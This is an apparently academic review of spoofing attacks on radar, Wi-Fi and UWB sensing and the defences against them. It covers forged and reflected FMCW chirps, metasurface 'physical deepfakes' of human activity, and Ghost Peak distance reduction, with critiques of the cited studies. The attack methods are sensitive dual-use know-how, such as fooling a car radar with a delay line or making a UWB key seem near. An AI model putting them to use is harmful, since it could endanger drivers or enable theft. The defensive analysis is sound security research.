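Changes between pulses give limited protection against some jammers described in their survey, which gradually drag a target's apparent position outwards. These jammers remain effective against radars with random frequencies or pulse intervals because they only need a delayed copy of the current pulse. Dragging the target inwards is harder because the copy has to arrive before the real echo, which is difficult when the radar's settings are unpredictable.

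An FMCW chirp gives the forger more room than that. It is long and, apart from its starting point, completely regular. A forger who knows the slope and has measured the start frequency and phase can calculate the rest. If that takes 2 microseconds of a 30-microsecond chirp, about 28 remain in which to transmit a calculated copy. The forger can even run the copy slightly ahead, so the false object doesn't have to lie behind the forger. The equipment of Sun and colleagues could not switch from listening to transmitting fast enough to do this, which is a limit of one testbed and may not hold for the next. (A reflector needs no copy at all.)

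*BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) changes the waveform within the chirp. The radar cuts each chirp into N equal sub-chirps and sends them in random order. The name refers to Bluetooth, which also hops between frequencies. All sub-chirps have the same slope, so a real object produces a tone of the same frequency in each of them. If a forger sends an ordinary chirp, the tone it produces jumps in frequency whenever the forger's signal and the radar's are in different parts of the band.

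Shuffling creates a problem for the radar itself. The distance resolution of a chirp is c/2B, where B is the bandwidth it sweeps. A 300 MHz chirp can separate objects half a metre apart, but one of four sub-chirps covers only 75 MHz and can separate them only at 2 metres. To recover the full resolution, the radar has to join the pieces. If it joins them in the order in which it sent them, the object's tone breaks at every join, because its phase depends on the start frequency of the sub-chirp:

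phase of sub-chirp k = 2π(fₖτ − Sτ²/2).

In an ordinary chirp, each fₖ follows from the previous one and the phase is continuous. Moon and colleagues therefore put the received pieces back into ascending order of frequency before the Fourier transform. This removes the phase breaks and restores the resolution to c/2B. The forged signal stays scattered because the reordering matches only the sequence the radar sent.

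The length of the sub-chirps also matters. The receiver samples at a rate fₛ, and frequencies that differ by a whole multiple of fₛ look the same after sampling. In an example from Moon and colleagues, fₛ is 100 MHz, each sub-chirp covers 200 MHz and the forger's tone is at 70 MHz. Every hop moves the tone by a multiple of 200 MHz, so it still appears at 70 MHz after sampling and the shuffling has no effect. With sub-chirps of 133⅓ MHz, the tone would appear at three different frequencies.

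Moon and colleagues report that shuffling suppresses forged and accidental signals in simulation. Their forger copies the conventional chirp and doesn't follow the hops, but part of the forged signal still gets through. A random ordering leaves one piece on average in its original place, however many pieces there are, and that piece contributes to a false object at the intended distance. With four sub-chirps, the false object's amplitude is on average a quarter of what it would be without shuffling, a loss of 12 dB. With sixteen, the loss is 24 dB. A forger with a 35 dB advantage in signal strength could overcome either loss, although the scattered remainder of the signal would be conspicuous.

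Splitting the chirp into smaller pieces also gives a forger less time to react. If a 30-microsecond chirp is split into sixteen pieces, each lasts 1.9 microseconds, about as long as Sun and colleagues needed to recognise a chirp. But the radar also loses signal. An echo from 150 metres arrives a microsecond late, so for the first microsecond after each hop, more than half of the piece, it still carries the previous piece's frequency and yields no usable tone. The derivation in *BlueFMCW* omits this loss because it treats the tone as present throughout. Shorter pieces alone can't shut out a forger who reacts faster than the longest echo delay the radar must allow for.

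### What randomness costs

Random start frequencies interfere with the measurement of speed, which relies on comparing the phase of an object's echo across chirps. Raising the start frequency by 100 MHz shifts the phase of an echo from 50 metres away by 33 cycles. The radar can correct for this if it knows the distance exactly, but an error of half a metre leaves a third of a cycle uncorrected, so the echoes from different chirps no longer add in phase. Random starting phases don't have this drawback because they cancel in the mixer, but they protect less because the forged echo still appears at the distance the attacker chose.

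When the contributions don't line up, energy from a strong object leaks into neighbouring cells as sidelobes, which can hide weaker objects. Calatrava and colleagues describe two ways to limit this. Compressed sensing assumes that the scene contains only a few objects and searches for the set that best explains the signal. It produces low sidelobes but takes a lot of computation, and it makes errors if the assumption is wrong or the grid of distances and speeds is too coarse. The radar can instead use codes designed to preserve coherence. These need less computation, but an advanced jammer may learn a fixed code.

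The radar hardware must also be able to produce the unpredictable waveform. Moon and colleagues reject phase changes within a chirp for car radars because abrupt changes require costly equipment. Bazzi and colleagues note that changing the chirp frequency at will takes considerable effort to implement.

Bandwidth may be the tightest constraint. Bazzi and colleagues studied accidental interference on a simulated highway where every vehicle has a radar with the same settings. Each radar picks a new start frequency for every frame in one scheme and for every chirp in another. By their formula, the chance that two randomly placed chirps overlap by at least half is 5 per cent for a front radar with 150 MHz chirps in a 3 GHz band, but 75 per cent for a corner radar with 1.5 GHz chirps in a band of the same width. The wide chirps give the corner radar a resolution of 10 centimetres instead of a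 metre, but leave it little room to vary its start frequency.

With enough bandwidth, changing the frequency for every chirp worked far better than changing it for every frame, but in a narrow band it worked worse. Bazzi and colleagues count a frame as lost when 5 per cent of its chirps collide with another signal. In a crowded band, a radar that changes frequency at every chirp will almost always have a few collisions per frame, while one that changes once per frame sometimes gets a frame without any. With less than 1.5 GHz available and more than 20 potential interferers, the probability of losing three frames in a row was well above 50 per cent under either scheme.

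The advice for narrow bands doesn't apply to deliberate forgery. In the study's front-radar example, a frame's 2,000 chirps last 12.8 milliseconds, and one chirp lasts about 5 microseconds. A forger whose receiver covers the band could learn the new frequency from the first chirp and use it for the rest of the frame. Changing the frequency for every chirp cuts the time a forger has to learn and use it from milliseconds to microseconds. The study did not model such a forger, and its interfering radars don't monitor the signals of the radars they disrupt.

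A radar that receives only its own echoes can keep its random waveform choices secret, but a system that also carries data has to share them with the receiver. The secret sequences in Wi-Fi and ultra-wideband standards have to be shared too. Boroujeni, Rou and colleagues (2025), in *A Secure ISAC Waveform Design Framework via Random Frequency and PRI Agility*, propose a randomized waveform for integrated sensing and communication (ISAC), in which one signal both senses and carries data. Two secret sequences set the start time and base frequency of each pulse, so the pulse repetition interval (PRI), the time between pulses, varies. The transmitter and receiver agree on the sequences in advance or derive them from the radio channel between them, which both can measure.

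In their simulation, an eavesdropper without the sequences gets about half of the transmitted bits wrong at every signal strength, which is no better than guessing, while the intended receiver's error rate approaches zero. They also report narrow peaks and low sidelobes, which suggests that the radar can still sense well with random timing and frequencies. However, some of those curves are averages over many random draws, while a radar has to work with one draw at a time.

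The result doesn't show that the waveform would stop a forger, because the simulated eavesdropper only listens. The simulation also assumes that she guesses the sequences instead of measuring the pulses, which favors the defender. The simulated system has a bandwidth of 200 MHz, and each pulse uses ten hop frequencies, which occupy 50 MHz at the spacing the design requires. That leaves only four base frequencies, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time, and a receiver covering the whole 200 MHz could detect which one is in use. The random timing adds uncertainty only until the pulse begins.

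### Recognising the energy that remains

An outdated copy still adds energy to the received signal, which a defender can look for. Sun and colleagues built a detector called waveform fingerprinting. It first scales each received chirp to a standard strength to reduce the effect of distance. It then computes the standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur) for the magnitude and phase of the chirp's 256 samples. A one-class support vector machine decides whether these six numbers look normal. It learns a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside, so training needs no examples of attacks.

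Sun and colleagues trained the detector on 3,000 clean signals and report 98.9 per cent accuracy on 3,000 forged ones. Because the test set as described contains only forged signals, this figure is a detection rate, and a detector that flagged every signal would score 100 per cent. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. Their radar sends about 30,000 chirps a second, so even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 300 false alarms a second, unless the system combined many chirps before raising an alarm. A large truck driving into view also changes the shape of the received signal, and the paper doesn't report how the detector responds to such changes. They did not test the detector against a forger who adjusts power or adds noise to bring the six statistics back to normal.

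Random waveforms offer no defence against an attacker who transmits plain noise, because noise doesn't need to match the chirp. Ordean and Garcia used noise to remove real objects from a radar's output. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, random noise shifted the measured direction of real objects by up to 5 degrees. At 40 metres that is 3.5 metres to the side, about the width of a lane. Their random-phase experiment did not include this attack. Moon and colleagues argue that a radar can recognise noise-like jamming and the vehicle can then switch to other sensors, which is better than braking for a car that doesn't exist. This works only if the radar recognises the noise and the other sensors are good enough to take over.

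### No tests with a learned model

None of these studies tested a randomised waveform together with a learned model that interprets the radar's output. Sun and colleagues traced the effects of their attacks through to the driving software but tested their defences only on the radar signal. Bazzi and colleagues calculated the probability of failure, and Boroujeni and colleagues measured bit errors and the sharpness of the radar's response. The support vector machine learns from data, but it only checks whether a signal is normal and doesn't identify objects.

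An unpredictable waveform should offer some protection, because an adversarial perturbation has to add the right values in the right cells, and random phases scramble it before it reaches the model. If the attacker averages over the radar's random choices, as in expectation over transformation, the independent random phases average to zero. But many models use only the magnitude of each cell, and magnitudes don't average to zero. The attacker would still control how much energy arrives and, if the radar changes only the phases, the distance at which it appears. It is unknown whether that is enough to fool a network.

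Randomisation could also make the model worse. Sidelobes and smeared interference change the background of the range-Doppler map, and these changes are absent from the ordinary radar recordings used to train the network. A classical detector may ignore a streak across all speeds, but a network might give it almost any label. It would be useful to retrain the network on randomised recordings, compare its accuracy on clean scenes with the original's, and then test the complete system against a forger who knows how the radar makes its random choices and can react within a chirp.

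## What stops an attacker who reflects the sensor's own signal?

A random waveform can defeat an attacker who sends an outdated copy, but a reflector sends back whatever arrives. Its echo therefore carries the secret phase, start frequency and slope of the chirp that produced it. Vennam, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *mmSpoof* that the reflection even stops when the radar goes silent to catch a forger. The attacker can alter the echo on its way back without learning the secret values.

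### What a reflector can change

Passive objects alter the echo through their shape and material alone. Radio fingerprinting, which recognises a transmitter by its hardware quirks, can expose an attacker who uses electronic equipment, but a passive object has no transmitter to fingerprint. TileMask uses steel-foil tiles to hide objects from learned detectors. *MetaWave* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses cheap tags made of readily available materials to hide an object or create a false one. *mmVanish* extends the hiding attack to several radars. In *Practical Reflection Manipulation on mmWave-Based Physical Intrusion Detection*, Akinwale, Gao and colleagues (2025) manipulated reflections to get past an indoor intrusion detector.

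Electronic reflectors can shift the echo's frequency, which an FMCW radar measures as a change in distance. Raising the echo's frequency brings it closer to that of the rising chirp, so the object seems nearer, while lowering it makes the object seem farther away. Lazaro, Porcel and colleagues (2022), in *Spoofing Attacks on FMCW Radars with Low-Cost Backscatter Tags*, did this with a battery-powered tag 12 centimetres long. The tag switches an amplifier on and off between two antennas, shifting the echo both up and down and creating two phantoms, one nearer than the tag and one farther away. They estimate that the tag's echo is about as strong as a car's.

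The mmSpoof device uses mixers instead of a switch and produces a single phantom. A frequency shift changes the phantom's apparent distance and, by changing the phase from one chirp to the next, its apparent speed. But the speed reading repeats every time the shift grows by 1/T, where T is the interval between chirps. The radar that Vennam and colleagues attacked had a 250-microsecond interval, so the reading repeated every 4 kHz, a shift that moves the phantom by only about 30 centimetres. An attacker using mmSpoof can therefore choose the distance in steps of about 30 centimetres and set the speed with an additional shift of less than 4 kHz.

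Vennam and colleagues tested the device outdoors against a commercial 24 GHz radar, at distances of up to 100 metres. With the radar on a moving car, the median error was 1.8 per cent for the false distance and 2.7 per cent for the false speed. They report these as "success rates" of about 98 and 97 per cent, but the figures measure accuracy, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The device can't change the direction of the echo, so a phantom always appears on the reflector's own bearing, and an attacker has to be in the victim's lane to put one there.

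Metasurfaces are used mostly against Wi-Fi sensing. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems. IRShield, built to protect privacy, switches its elements at random to obscure real movement. RISiren switches between settings to imitate the Doppler shift (the change in frequency that a moving body causes) and can simulate a fall. In *MetaHeart*, Zivanovic, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a metasurface to feed false vital signs to a sensor, also to protect privacy.

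### The slope test

A frequency shift imitates a change of distance at only one chirp slope. By the beat-frequency formula, a shift of Δf moves the object by

Δd = cΔf / 2S.

A real object's measured distance doesn't depend on the slope S, so Lazaro and colleagues propose changing the slope and discarding any object whose measured distance changes. In the table, each echo appears to come from 25 metres at the first slope.

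| Source of the echo | Distance at 30 MHz per microsecond | Distance at 40 MHz per microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| Real car at 25 metres | 25 metres | 25 metres |
| Reflector at 35 metres that raises the frequency by 2 MHz | 25 metres | 27.5 metres |
| The same reflector, readjusted to 2.67 MHz for the new slope | 25 metres | 25 metres |
| Reflector at 15 metres that adds a delay of 67 nanoseconds | 25 metres | 25 metres |

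The 2 MHz shift corresponds to 10 metres at the first slope but only 7.5 metres at the second, so changing the slope moves the phantom and reveals that it is false. Lazaro and colleagues have shown this only in simulation, because their radar kit couldn't vary its slope. They simulated a real target at 15 metres and a tag at 10 metres whose phantoms were offset by 5 metres. When they doubled the slope, only the phantoms moved.

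The test can miss small offsets. Raising the chirp slope from 30 to 40 MHz per microsecond moves a phantom by a quarter of its offset, so a radar that can distinguish positions a metre apart would miss offsets below about 4 metres. Doubling the slope from 30 to 60 lowers that limit to about 2 metres. However, a steeper chirp must either use more bandwidth or be shorter, which leaves less time to collect the echo.

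The test also misses an attack on speed alone. At 24 GHz, a shift of 1 kHz adds about 6 metres per second whatever the slope, but at a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond it changes the object's apparent distance by only 5 millimetres. Lazaro and colleagues note that their own tag would still be conspicuous because it produces two equally strong peaks with opposite speed offsets, whereas the mmSpoof device produces only one. But a car that appears to approach at 6 metres per second and never gets closer will fail a simple check for implausible movement. To pass that check for even one second, the attacker has to change the apparent distance by 6 metres, which the slope test can detect.

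### Can the attacker compensate?

An attacker who knows the new slope can adjust the shift to match, as in the third row of the table. The mmSpoof device already measures the slope from the radar's own signal, with a median error below 0.05 per cent. If the radar changes its slope only between frames, as Lazaro and colleagues propose, the attacker can measure the slope from the first chirps of a frame and adjust the shift for the rest.

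Vennam and colleagues accept that changing the slope for every chirp would make their estimates outdated, but warn that it would greatly complicate the radar's processing. An attacker with faster equipment might measure the slope in the first microsecond or two of each chirp and adjust immediately. The attacker would also have to restart the added tone at the right phase each time, or the phantom would have no definite speed. For a 2 MHz tone, a timing error of 50 nanoseconds is a tenth of a cycle. Vennam and colleagues consider synchronisation with individual chirps impractical over the air, but this timing requirement is looser than the forger's, for whom a 50-nanosecond error shifts the phantom by 7.5 metres.

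Small changes in timing may work as well as changes in slope. A 2 MHz tone completes exactly 500 cycles in 250 microseconds, so it leaves the phantom's speed unchanged. If the radar waits another 0.1 microseconds before each chirp, the tone gains a fifth of a cycle every time, which a 24 GHz radar measures as a false speed of about 5 metres per second. If the extra wait varies at random, the phantom has no definite speed. The phase of a real car's echo hardly changes in a tenth of a microsecond. This follows from the formulas in *mmSpoof*, which lists chirp time among the settings a radar could randomise, but Vennam and colleagues didn't test this defence.

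Random start frequencies should have a similar effect. To measure speed, the radar would correct the phases using the phantom's apparent distance, but the actual phases depend on the reflector's distance. If the two distances differ by 10 metres, a 100 MHz change in start frequency leaves an error of almost seven cycles. Vennam and colleagues argue that their device withstands frequency hopping because the echo preserves the hops, which is right for the phantom's distance, but the phase error would still affect the speed measurement. An attacker could again try to compensate for the error chirp by chirp.

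A true delay line passes all of these tests. It delays the signal by a fixed time δ, so the beat frequency becomes S(τ + δ). The radar divides this by S and gets the same distance at every slope. The phase also matches that distance at every start frequency. To add 10 metres to the measured distance, the attacker needs a delay of 67 nanoseconds, which about 13 metres of ordinary coaxial cable provides. The attacker doesn't need to measure the radar's settings.

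But a delay can only add distance, so an attacker driving ahead of the victim can't use one to make the car ahead seem closer, which is the obvious way to trigger emergency braking. This is why Vennam and colleagues chose a frequency shift. Detecting frequency shifts therefore still helps a radar, because any phantom it misses appears farther away than the device that made it. Passive tags pass the slope test too, since their echoes travel real distances.

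### Replaying a recorded event over Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi sensing has no chirp slope to vary, and a metasurface near the devices can change the channel as fast as the receiver measures it. Kortz and colleagues used this to reproduce recordings of real events. They call the results physical deepfakes, and write the channel as

H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c).

The first term contains the direct signal and the reflections from walls and furniture. H_event contains the reflections from a person who moves or breathes, and H_meta(c) is what the metasurface adds when its elements are in configuration c. Each element can be in one of two states, which reverse the sign of its reflection, so

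H_meta(c) = Σ r(cₗ)Hₗ, with r(cₗ) = +1 or −1,

where Hₗ is the path from the transmitter to the receiver by way of element l. In an empty room H_event is zero. The attacker looks for a series of configurations that makes H_meta follow the H_event of a recording, and the receiver then measures a person who isn't there.

The panel in the study measures 36 by 25 centimetres. Its 256 elements allow 2²⁵⁶ configurations, too many to try, so Kortz and colleagues measured the channel for a sample of them and trained a neural network, the surrogate, to predict it for the others. One part of the network adds up the contributions of the elements, as in the formula, and another learns how neighbouring elements affect each other. A gradient search then finds a configuration for each moment of the recording. This takes 3.5 seconds per moment on a data-centre graphics processor, but the attacker can finish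 the search in advance.

The surrogate needs measurements of how the panel affects the victim's channel, but the attacker cannot access the victim's receiver. The study therefore covers five ways to learn this effect or work without knowing it. The table gives each error as the energy of the difference between the deepfake and its target, relative to the target's energy.

| Setting | How the attacker learns what to imitate | Result |
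|---|---|---|
| Dishonest partner | Controls the transmitter, which can measure the same channel in the other direction | On one link and frequency, errors of −37.3 to −36.3 dB, against −41.1 dB between repeated measurements |
| Feedback eavesdropper | Reads channel reports that Wi-Fi devices send unencrypted | Misled all three respiration estimators tested |
| Physical replica | Rebuilds the victim's set-up in another room | Classifier chose the intended activity for 34.0 per cent of deepfakes |
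| Mirrored antenna | Puts an antenna in the room at the mirror image of the victim's position | Classifier chose the intended activity for 58.0 per cent of deepfakes |
| Cloned object | Visits once to measure an object's reflection, then imitates the object | Errors of −19.1 to −15.1 dB; no sensing system tested |

The eavesdropper intercepts beamforming feedback, the reports that let a router steer its signal towards a device. Some sensing systems use these reports in place of CSI, so the attacker sees the same data that the victim uses. Kortz and colleagues recorded a person breathing 10 times a minute and replayed the recording through the metasurface. Three respiration estimators returned rates close to the original: 9.8 breaths a minute from LeakyBeam, 10.2 from BFMSense and 10.0 from one by Kanda and others. The researchers hadn't designed the attack for any of the three. They tried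 only one breathing rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often it would. Encrypting the feedback would stop this eavesdropper from reading it.

The researchers tested the replica and the mirrored antenna against a pair of ordinary Wi-Fi chips with a small neural network that distinguished clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. The network classified 92.0 per cent of genuine recordings correctly. It assigned 58.0 per cent of the deepfakes made with the mirrored antenna to the intended activity, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers shuffled the same deepfakes in time, the figure fell to 19.3 per cent, so the network was responding to the imitated movement and not just to a disturbed channel.

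The replica did less well, at 34.0 per cent, but the network recognised only 46.7 per cent of the genuine recordings made for that attack, so much of the shortfall came from the recordings the attacker had to work from. In both settings, the network mostly classified the failed deepfakes as clapping or walking. They would not help an attacker who wants a system to report that someone sat down, but they would be enough to set off a motion alarm.

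All of this assumes that the room doesn't change between the measurements and the attack. Moving people or furniture makes the configurations outdated, though the dishonest partner and the eavesdropper can keep updating theirs. The attacker also needs physical access to place the panel, usually near the devices because its reflection weakens with distance. The study shows how to add an event to a still scene. Hiding a burglar would require cancelling reflections that the attacker can't predict, and the experiments didn't attempt that.

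### Can the measurement alone reveal a deepfake?

Kortz and colleagues argue that no check on the measurement alone can detect a successful physical deepfake. This must be true of a perfect copy. If deepfakes and real events produce the same measurements equally often, a detector will flag both equally often, so its detection rate will equal its false-alarm rate. A better classifier doesn't help, because its answer is correct for the data it receives.

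The deepfakes they produced were imperfect. Even in the best laboratory case, the error had 2.4 to 3 times the energy of the difference between repeated measurements. One sample may not stand out, but a detector that pools hundreds of them might detect that the channel is noisier than usual. In the activity tests, the error varied from packet to packet and appeared as noise across the whole Doppler spectrum, strong enough to mask slow movements. Kortz and colleagues didn't test a detector that looks for this noise, but they suggest computing whole sequences of configurations together to make them smoother, which might remove some of the noise.

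In the paper, a deepfake counts as successful only if its difference from the target falls within the range that covers 99 per cent of repeated measurements. This test is strict, because a real defender has no copy of the target to compare with and two real claps differ by much more than the test allows. Deepfakes that fail it may therefore still fool a classifier. But the test is also lenient, because it is applied to each moment separately and ignores patterns in the errors over time.

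A defender could also compare new measurements with old ones. Real events never repeat exactly, so a walk that matches an earlier one down to the noise is suspicious. This might catch an attacker who replays an event that the victim's sensor also recorded, but not one who recorded a new event in a replica. An attacker might also evade the check by adding small variations.

Earlier metasurface attacks are easier to spot in the raw channel data. Kortz and colleagues imitated the same event with RISiren's method and with their own. RISiren's method switched between two configurations, which produced the right Doppler pattern but appeared in the raw channel as a rectangular wave, with jumps that a moving body wouldn't cause. IRShield's random switching also produces abrupt jumps. A system that keeps only the Doppler spectrum discards this evidence.

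The comparison with RISiren is a single plotted example, with no detection or false-alarm rate. A working detector would also have to ignore jumps that the receiver itself causes, for instance when it adjusts its gain. An attacker who has read about such a detector can switch to a smoother method, as Kortz and colleagues did.

### More antennas, more bandwidth, less predictable placement

The attacker has to find one configuration of the metasurface that produces the right value on every antenna link and at every frequency simultaneously. This search gets harder as the receiver measures more of these values, called channel coefficients. For one moment of a clap, the error was −35.2 dB across 16 antenna links at a single frequency and −34.1 dB across a 160 MHz band on a single link. With all 16 links and the full band, the error for the clap rose to −26.7 dB. The forgery missed the success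 criterion but still reproduced the rough shape of the event. In this laboratory, adding antennas or bandwidth alone made little difference, while adding both raised the error energy roughly tenfold.

Noise in the victim's measurements helps the attacker. Kortz and colleagues added artificial noise and found that the attack's success rate approached 100 per cent as the noise increased. More links and wider bands raised the amount of noise the attacker needed to succeed. Part of the effect of noise comes from the success criterion, which tolerates larger errors when repeated measurements differ more. Still, a defender can't reject a deviation smaller than the sensor's own noise, so cheap, noisy receivers are harder to defend.

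These measurements support two countermeasures that Kortz and colleagues propose, measuring more coefficients and lowering the noise, but the team did not test a complete defence built on either. They also propose checking whether different links agree about an event, and hopping to frequencies outside the metasurface's range. The panel in the study works around 5 GHz, so if the sensor detected a person there but not at 2.4 GHz, the detection would be suspect. An attacker could respond by adding a second panel for the other band, or by dividing the antenna links among several panels. The advantage of extra antennas and bandwidth was measured against only one panel, which had 256 elements.

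Another defence is to keep the sensor's position or beam direction unpredictable, because the attacker has to build a replica that matches the victim's geometry and put the mirrored antenna in the right spot. Even with the same equipment and layout, the replica's response had a correlation of only 0.73 with that of the victim's set-up, compared with 0.96 between repeated measurements of the victim's set-up. Kortz and colleagues suggest random beam directions, which would make the attack harder in both settings, but they didn't test them.

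Moving the sensor would be less effective against an attacker who can observe the channel. After the researchers shifted the receiving antennas, they could retrain an existing surrogate with fewer than 1,000 measurements, compared with 30,000 for a new one. Their laboratory equipment took 0.13 seconds per measurement, so retraining would take about two minutes. A defender might notice the metasurface disturbing the channel during that time, although the attacker can keep the changes small and gradual.

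Of these attacks, cloning an object depends least on the sensor's position. Kortz and colleagues used the panel to match the reflections of two cardboard sheets with metallic tape and of an irregular metal object at seven neighbouring antennas at once. When they moved the panel through 44 centimetres without reconfiguring it, its reflection stayed closer to the intended object's than to the others' at every position. An unpredictable sensor position may therefore offer little protection against a false object, even if it makes a false fall or breath harder to produce. However, the targets were rigid objects, not people, and no classifier had to identify them.

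## Can hardware and cryptography prove that a measurement is authentic?

Cryptography protects an ordinary message by letting the recipient check who sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. A sensing signal doesn't fit this scheme, because the room is supposed to change it and the changes are the measurement. Suppose a Wi-Fi sensor reports that someone has fallen in the bathroom. Anyone who acts on that report relies on four separate claims:

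- The signal came from the right transmitter, such as the household's own router.
- No attacker altered the signal between the transmitter and the receiver.
- The sensing device didn't alter the readings or the result.
- The scene was real, so the reflections came from a person falling and not from a device imitating one.

It is easy to take evidence for one claim as evidence for another. The table shows how far the main mechanisms go.

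| Mechanism | What it can establish | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training sequence | A device with the key produced the signal | Reflectors, repeaters and a dishonest key holder |
| Authenticated encryption of channel reports | A key holder sent the report and nobody changed it | A false measurement inside the report |
| Hardware fingerprint | The signal resembles those of a known transmitter | Perturbations that mislead the fingerprinting model, and reflectors |
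| Trusted execution | Approved software processed the readings | Anything that changed the readings earlier |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A registered model computed the result from some input | A false input |

None of them can establish that the scene was real.

### Secret training fields in Wi-Fi

The Wi-Fi standard publishes the pilot s, so a stranger can send the same one. IEEE 802.11az, an amendment for ranging (measuring the distance between two devices), replaces the fixed training fields with secret ones. *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today* (2026) describes the procedure. The devices first agree on a key. They can do this through a lightweight exchange, without one joining the other's network. For each measurement, they combine a key seed with a counter to derive fresh keys, then generate the training waveforms from them. They also derive a validation code, which lets the receiver check that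 the waveform belongs to the expected key and counter value. The counter is meant to prevent waveforms from repeating, so that a recording of an earlier one is useless.

The amendment also silences the guard interval, the gap between training symbols. Wi-Fi normally fills this gap with a copy of the end of the next symbol, which would let an attacker see part of the secret in advance.

For sensing, a secret pilot would have much the same effect as random phases have on a radar. Suppose for simplicity that the pilot s on each subcarrier is +1 or −1, in an order the attacker doesn't know. A foreign signal a enters the channel estimate as a/s, so its sign flips at random from one subcarrier to the next. An attacker who wants to raise the estimate on ten neighbouring subcarriers will raise it on about five and lower it on the others, which turns the computed perturbation into noise. This noise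 could still set off an alarm that responds to any disturbance, unless the receiver discards measurements that fail validation.

Secret pilots do not protect against a transmitter that alters its own pilots, as the router did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. A transmitter with the key can scale s by a factor that varies smoothly with frequency. A room with different reflections could have produced the same channel estimate, so comparing the signal with s does not reveal the alteration. Authenticated pilots exclude outsiders but require trust in every device whose packets the sensor measures, which in a home may include a television or a smart plug.

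The 802.11az amendment defines secret training fields for ranging. A device that supports the sensing amendment, 802.11bf, doesn't necessarily use them.

### Channel reports in plain text

Attackers can get some of the channel measurements they need without attacking the pilots. They can try a manipulation, read the victim's measurement from the unencrypted beamforming feedback that Kortz and colleagues exploited, and correct the error.

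Authenticated encryption would stop outsiders from reading this feedback or forging a report. The router would have to decrypt each report in time to steer its signal before the report went out of date. Sensing systems that rely on overhearing other devices' reports would stop working without the keys. An attacker could still place an antenna in the room and measure a similar channel directly, as Kortz and colleagues did. Encryption also doesn't check whether a report was true before it was encrypted.

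### Ghost Peak

Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio shows how well a secret sequence protects a measurement once attackers start to study the receiver. Phones, tracking tags and cars use UWB to measure the distance between two cooperating devices, for example to unlock a car only when the owner's phone is near. This is ranging rather than RF sensing, but the FiRa Consortium (2025), an industry group that promotes UWB, expects the forthcoming IEEE 802.15.4ab standard to add sensing. The draft was still going through ballots in January 2026, according to an IEEE mailing list.

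The current standard, IEEE 802.15.4z, includes a scrambled timestamp sequence. Both devices feed a shared 128-bit key and a counter into the AES cipher, which yields 4,096 unpredictable bits in a typical packet. Each bit sets the polarity of a pulse about 2 nanoseconds long. To make the devices seem closer together, an attacker would have to send the right pulses early, without knowing their polarities. Even an attacker who could read a pulse while it was arriving would shorten the measured distance by less than 60 centimetres.

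The pulses are only 16 nanoseconds apart and reflections smear them into each other, so the receiver can't check them one by one. Instead, it slides a copy of the expected sequence along the received signal and computes how well the two match at each offset. Each path the signal takes through the room produces a peak in the match. The strongest peak may belong to a reflection, for example when the phone is in a back pocket and the owner's body weakens the direct signal. The receiver therefore looks for a smaller peak shortly before the strongest one and takes it as the direct path.

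In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) attacked this search. Their 65-dollar device transmitted a random sequence on top of the genuine one without knowing the key. A random sequence matches the expected one poorly, but it produces many small peaks by chance, and the receiver sometimes mistook an early one for the direct path. The device sent the random sequence at high power and the preamble, the known pattern that announces a packet, at low power, so the receiver didn't treat the forgery as a new packet. The attack's timing had to be accurate to only about 5 microseconds, although the targeted devices measure time to a fraction of a nanosecond.

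Leu and colleagues tested iPhones with each other, with other Apple products and with chips from NXP and Qorvo. Depending on the pair, between 1.9 and 4.3 per cent of measured distances were too short, by up to 12 metres. The attacker couldn't choose the size of the error, but a car thief needs only one measurement below the threshold. At a success rate of 4 per cent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 17 measurements. Leu and colleagues give one in 2²⁰ as a typical false-acceptance rate for gates. At that rate, the attacker would need about 727,000 measurements for the same chance. The length of the secret sequence therefore doesn't reliably indicate how secure the system is.

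A simple filter catches many of these errors. In one of its software interfaces, Apple discards any distance that differs by more than a metre from the median of the last eleven. Leu and colleagues found that Apple doesn't apply this filter to third-party devices, and they note that an application that must react at once can't wait for the many measurements it needs. A receiver could also search a shorter interval for the direct path, which would limit how much distance an attacker can remove, but it would then fail more often when the key is in a pocket.

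### A receiver with a proof

Two years later, Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues (2023) at Apple, whose chips had been the main targets, responded with a stronger attack and a new receiver design in *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB*. They agree that a receiver that only compares peaks with a threshold is insecure. Their attack lets the attacker choose where the fake peak lands, whereas its position in *Ghost Peak* is random. In their simulation, the fake peak appeared 16 nanoseconds before the true one, and radio travels 4.8 metres in that time.

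The attack exploits a correction the receiver makes. Any finite random sequence slightly resembles shifted copies of itself by chance, and a well-designed receiver calculates and removes the resulting false peaks. The attacker calculates the same resemblances from the pulses already sent and shapes the attack signal so that the correction creates an early peak.

The new receiver avoids using the secret sequence to clean up its own measurement. To test whether a possible direct path is genuine, it takes three steps:

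1. It estimates the later reflections from the preamble, which arrives before the secret sequence, and subtracts them.
2. It limits each sample xₙ to values between −1 and +1, so that no burst of power can dominate the result.
3. It multiplies each sample by the expected pulse sₙ (+1 or −1), adds the products and accepts the path if the score T reaches a threshold γ:

T = (1/√Q) Σ xₙsₙ ≥ γ,

where Q is the number of pulses. If the supposed path is earlier than the true one, the attacker must produce xₙ before sₙ has reached anyone. Each product is then as likely to lower the score as to raise it, whatever the attacker sends. A sum of such bounded, unpredictable steps rarely gets far from zero, and Luo and colleagues prove that

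P(accept a false early path) ≤ exp(−γ²/2).

A threshold of 5.3 keeps this below one in a million. With 8,192 pulses and no noise, a genuine path would score about 90, so a much weaker signal could still pass. In simulation, the receiver recognised more than 99 per cent of direct paths whose power was a hundredth of the noise power, even when the permitted false-acceptance rate was one in 2⁴⁸.

The proof allows an error of a few nanoseconds, partly because the attacker may run a slower clock than the genuine transmitter. With Luo and colleagues' example values, the allowed error is about 5 nanoseconds, or 1.5 metres of travel. They tested the design only in simulation, with perfect synchronisation. Chip makers keep their algorithms private, as Leu and colleagues found, so a buyer can't tell from the standard's name whether a phone contains this kind of receiver.

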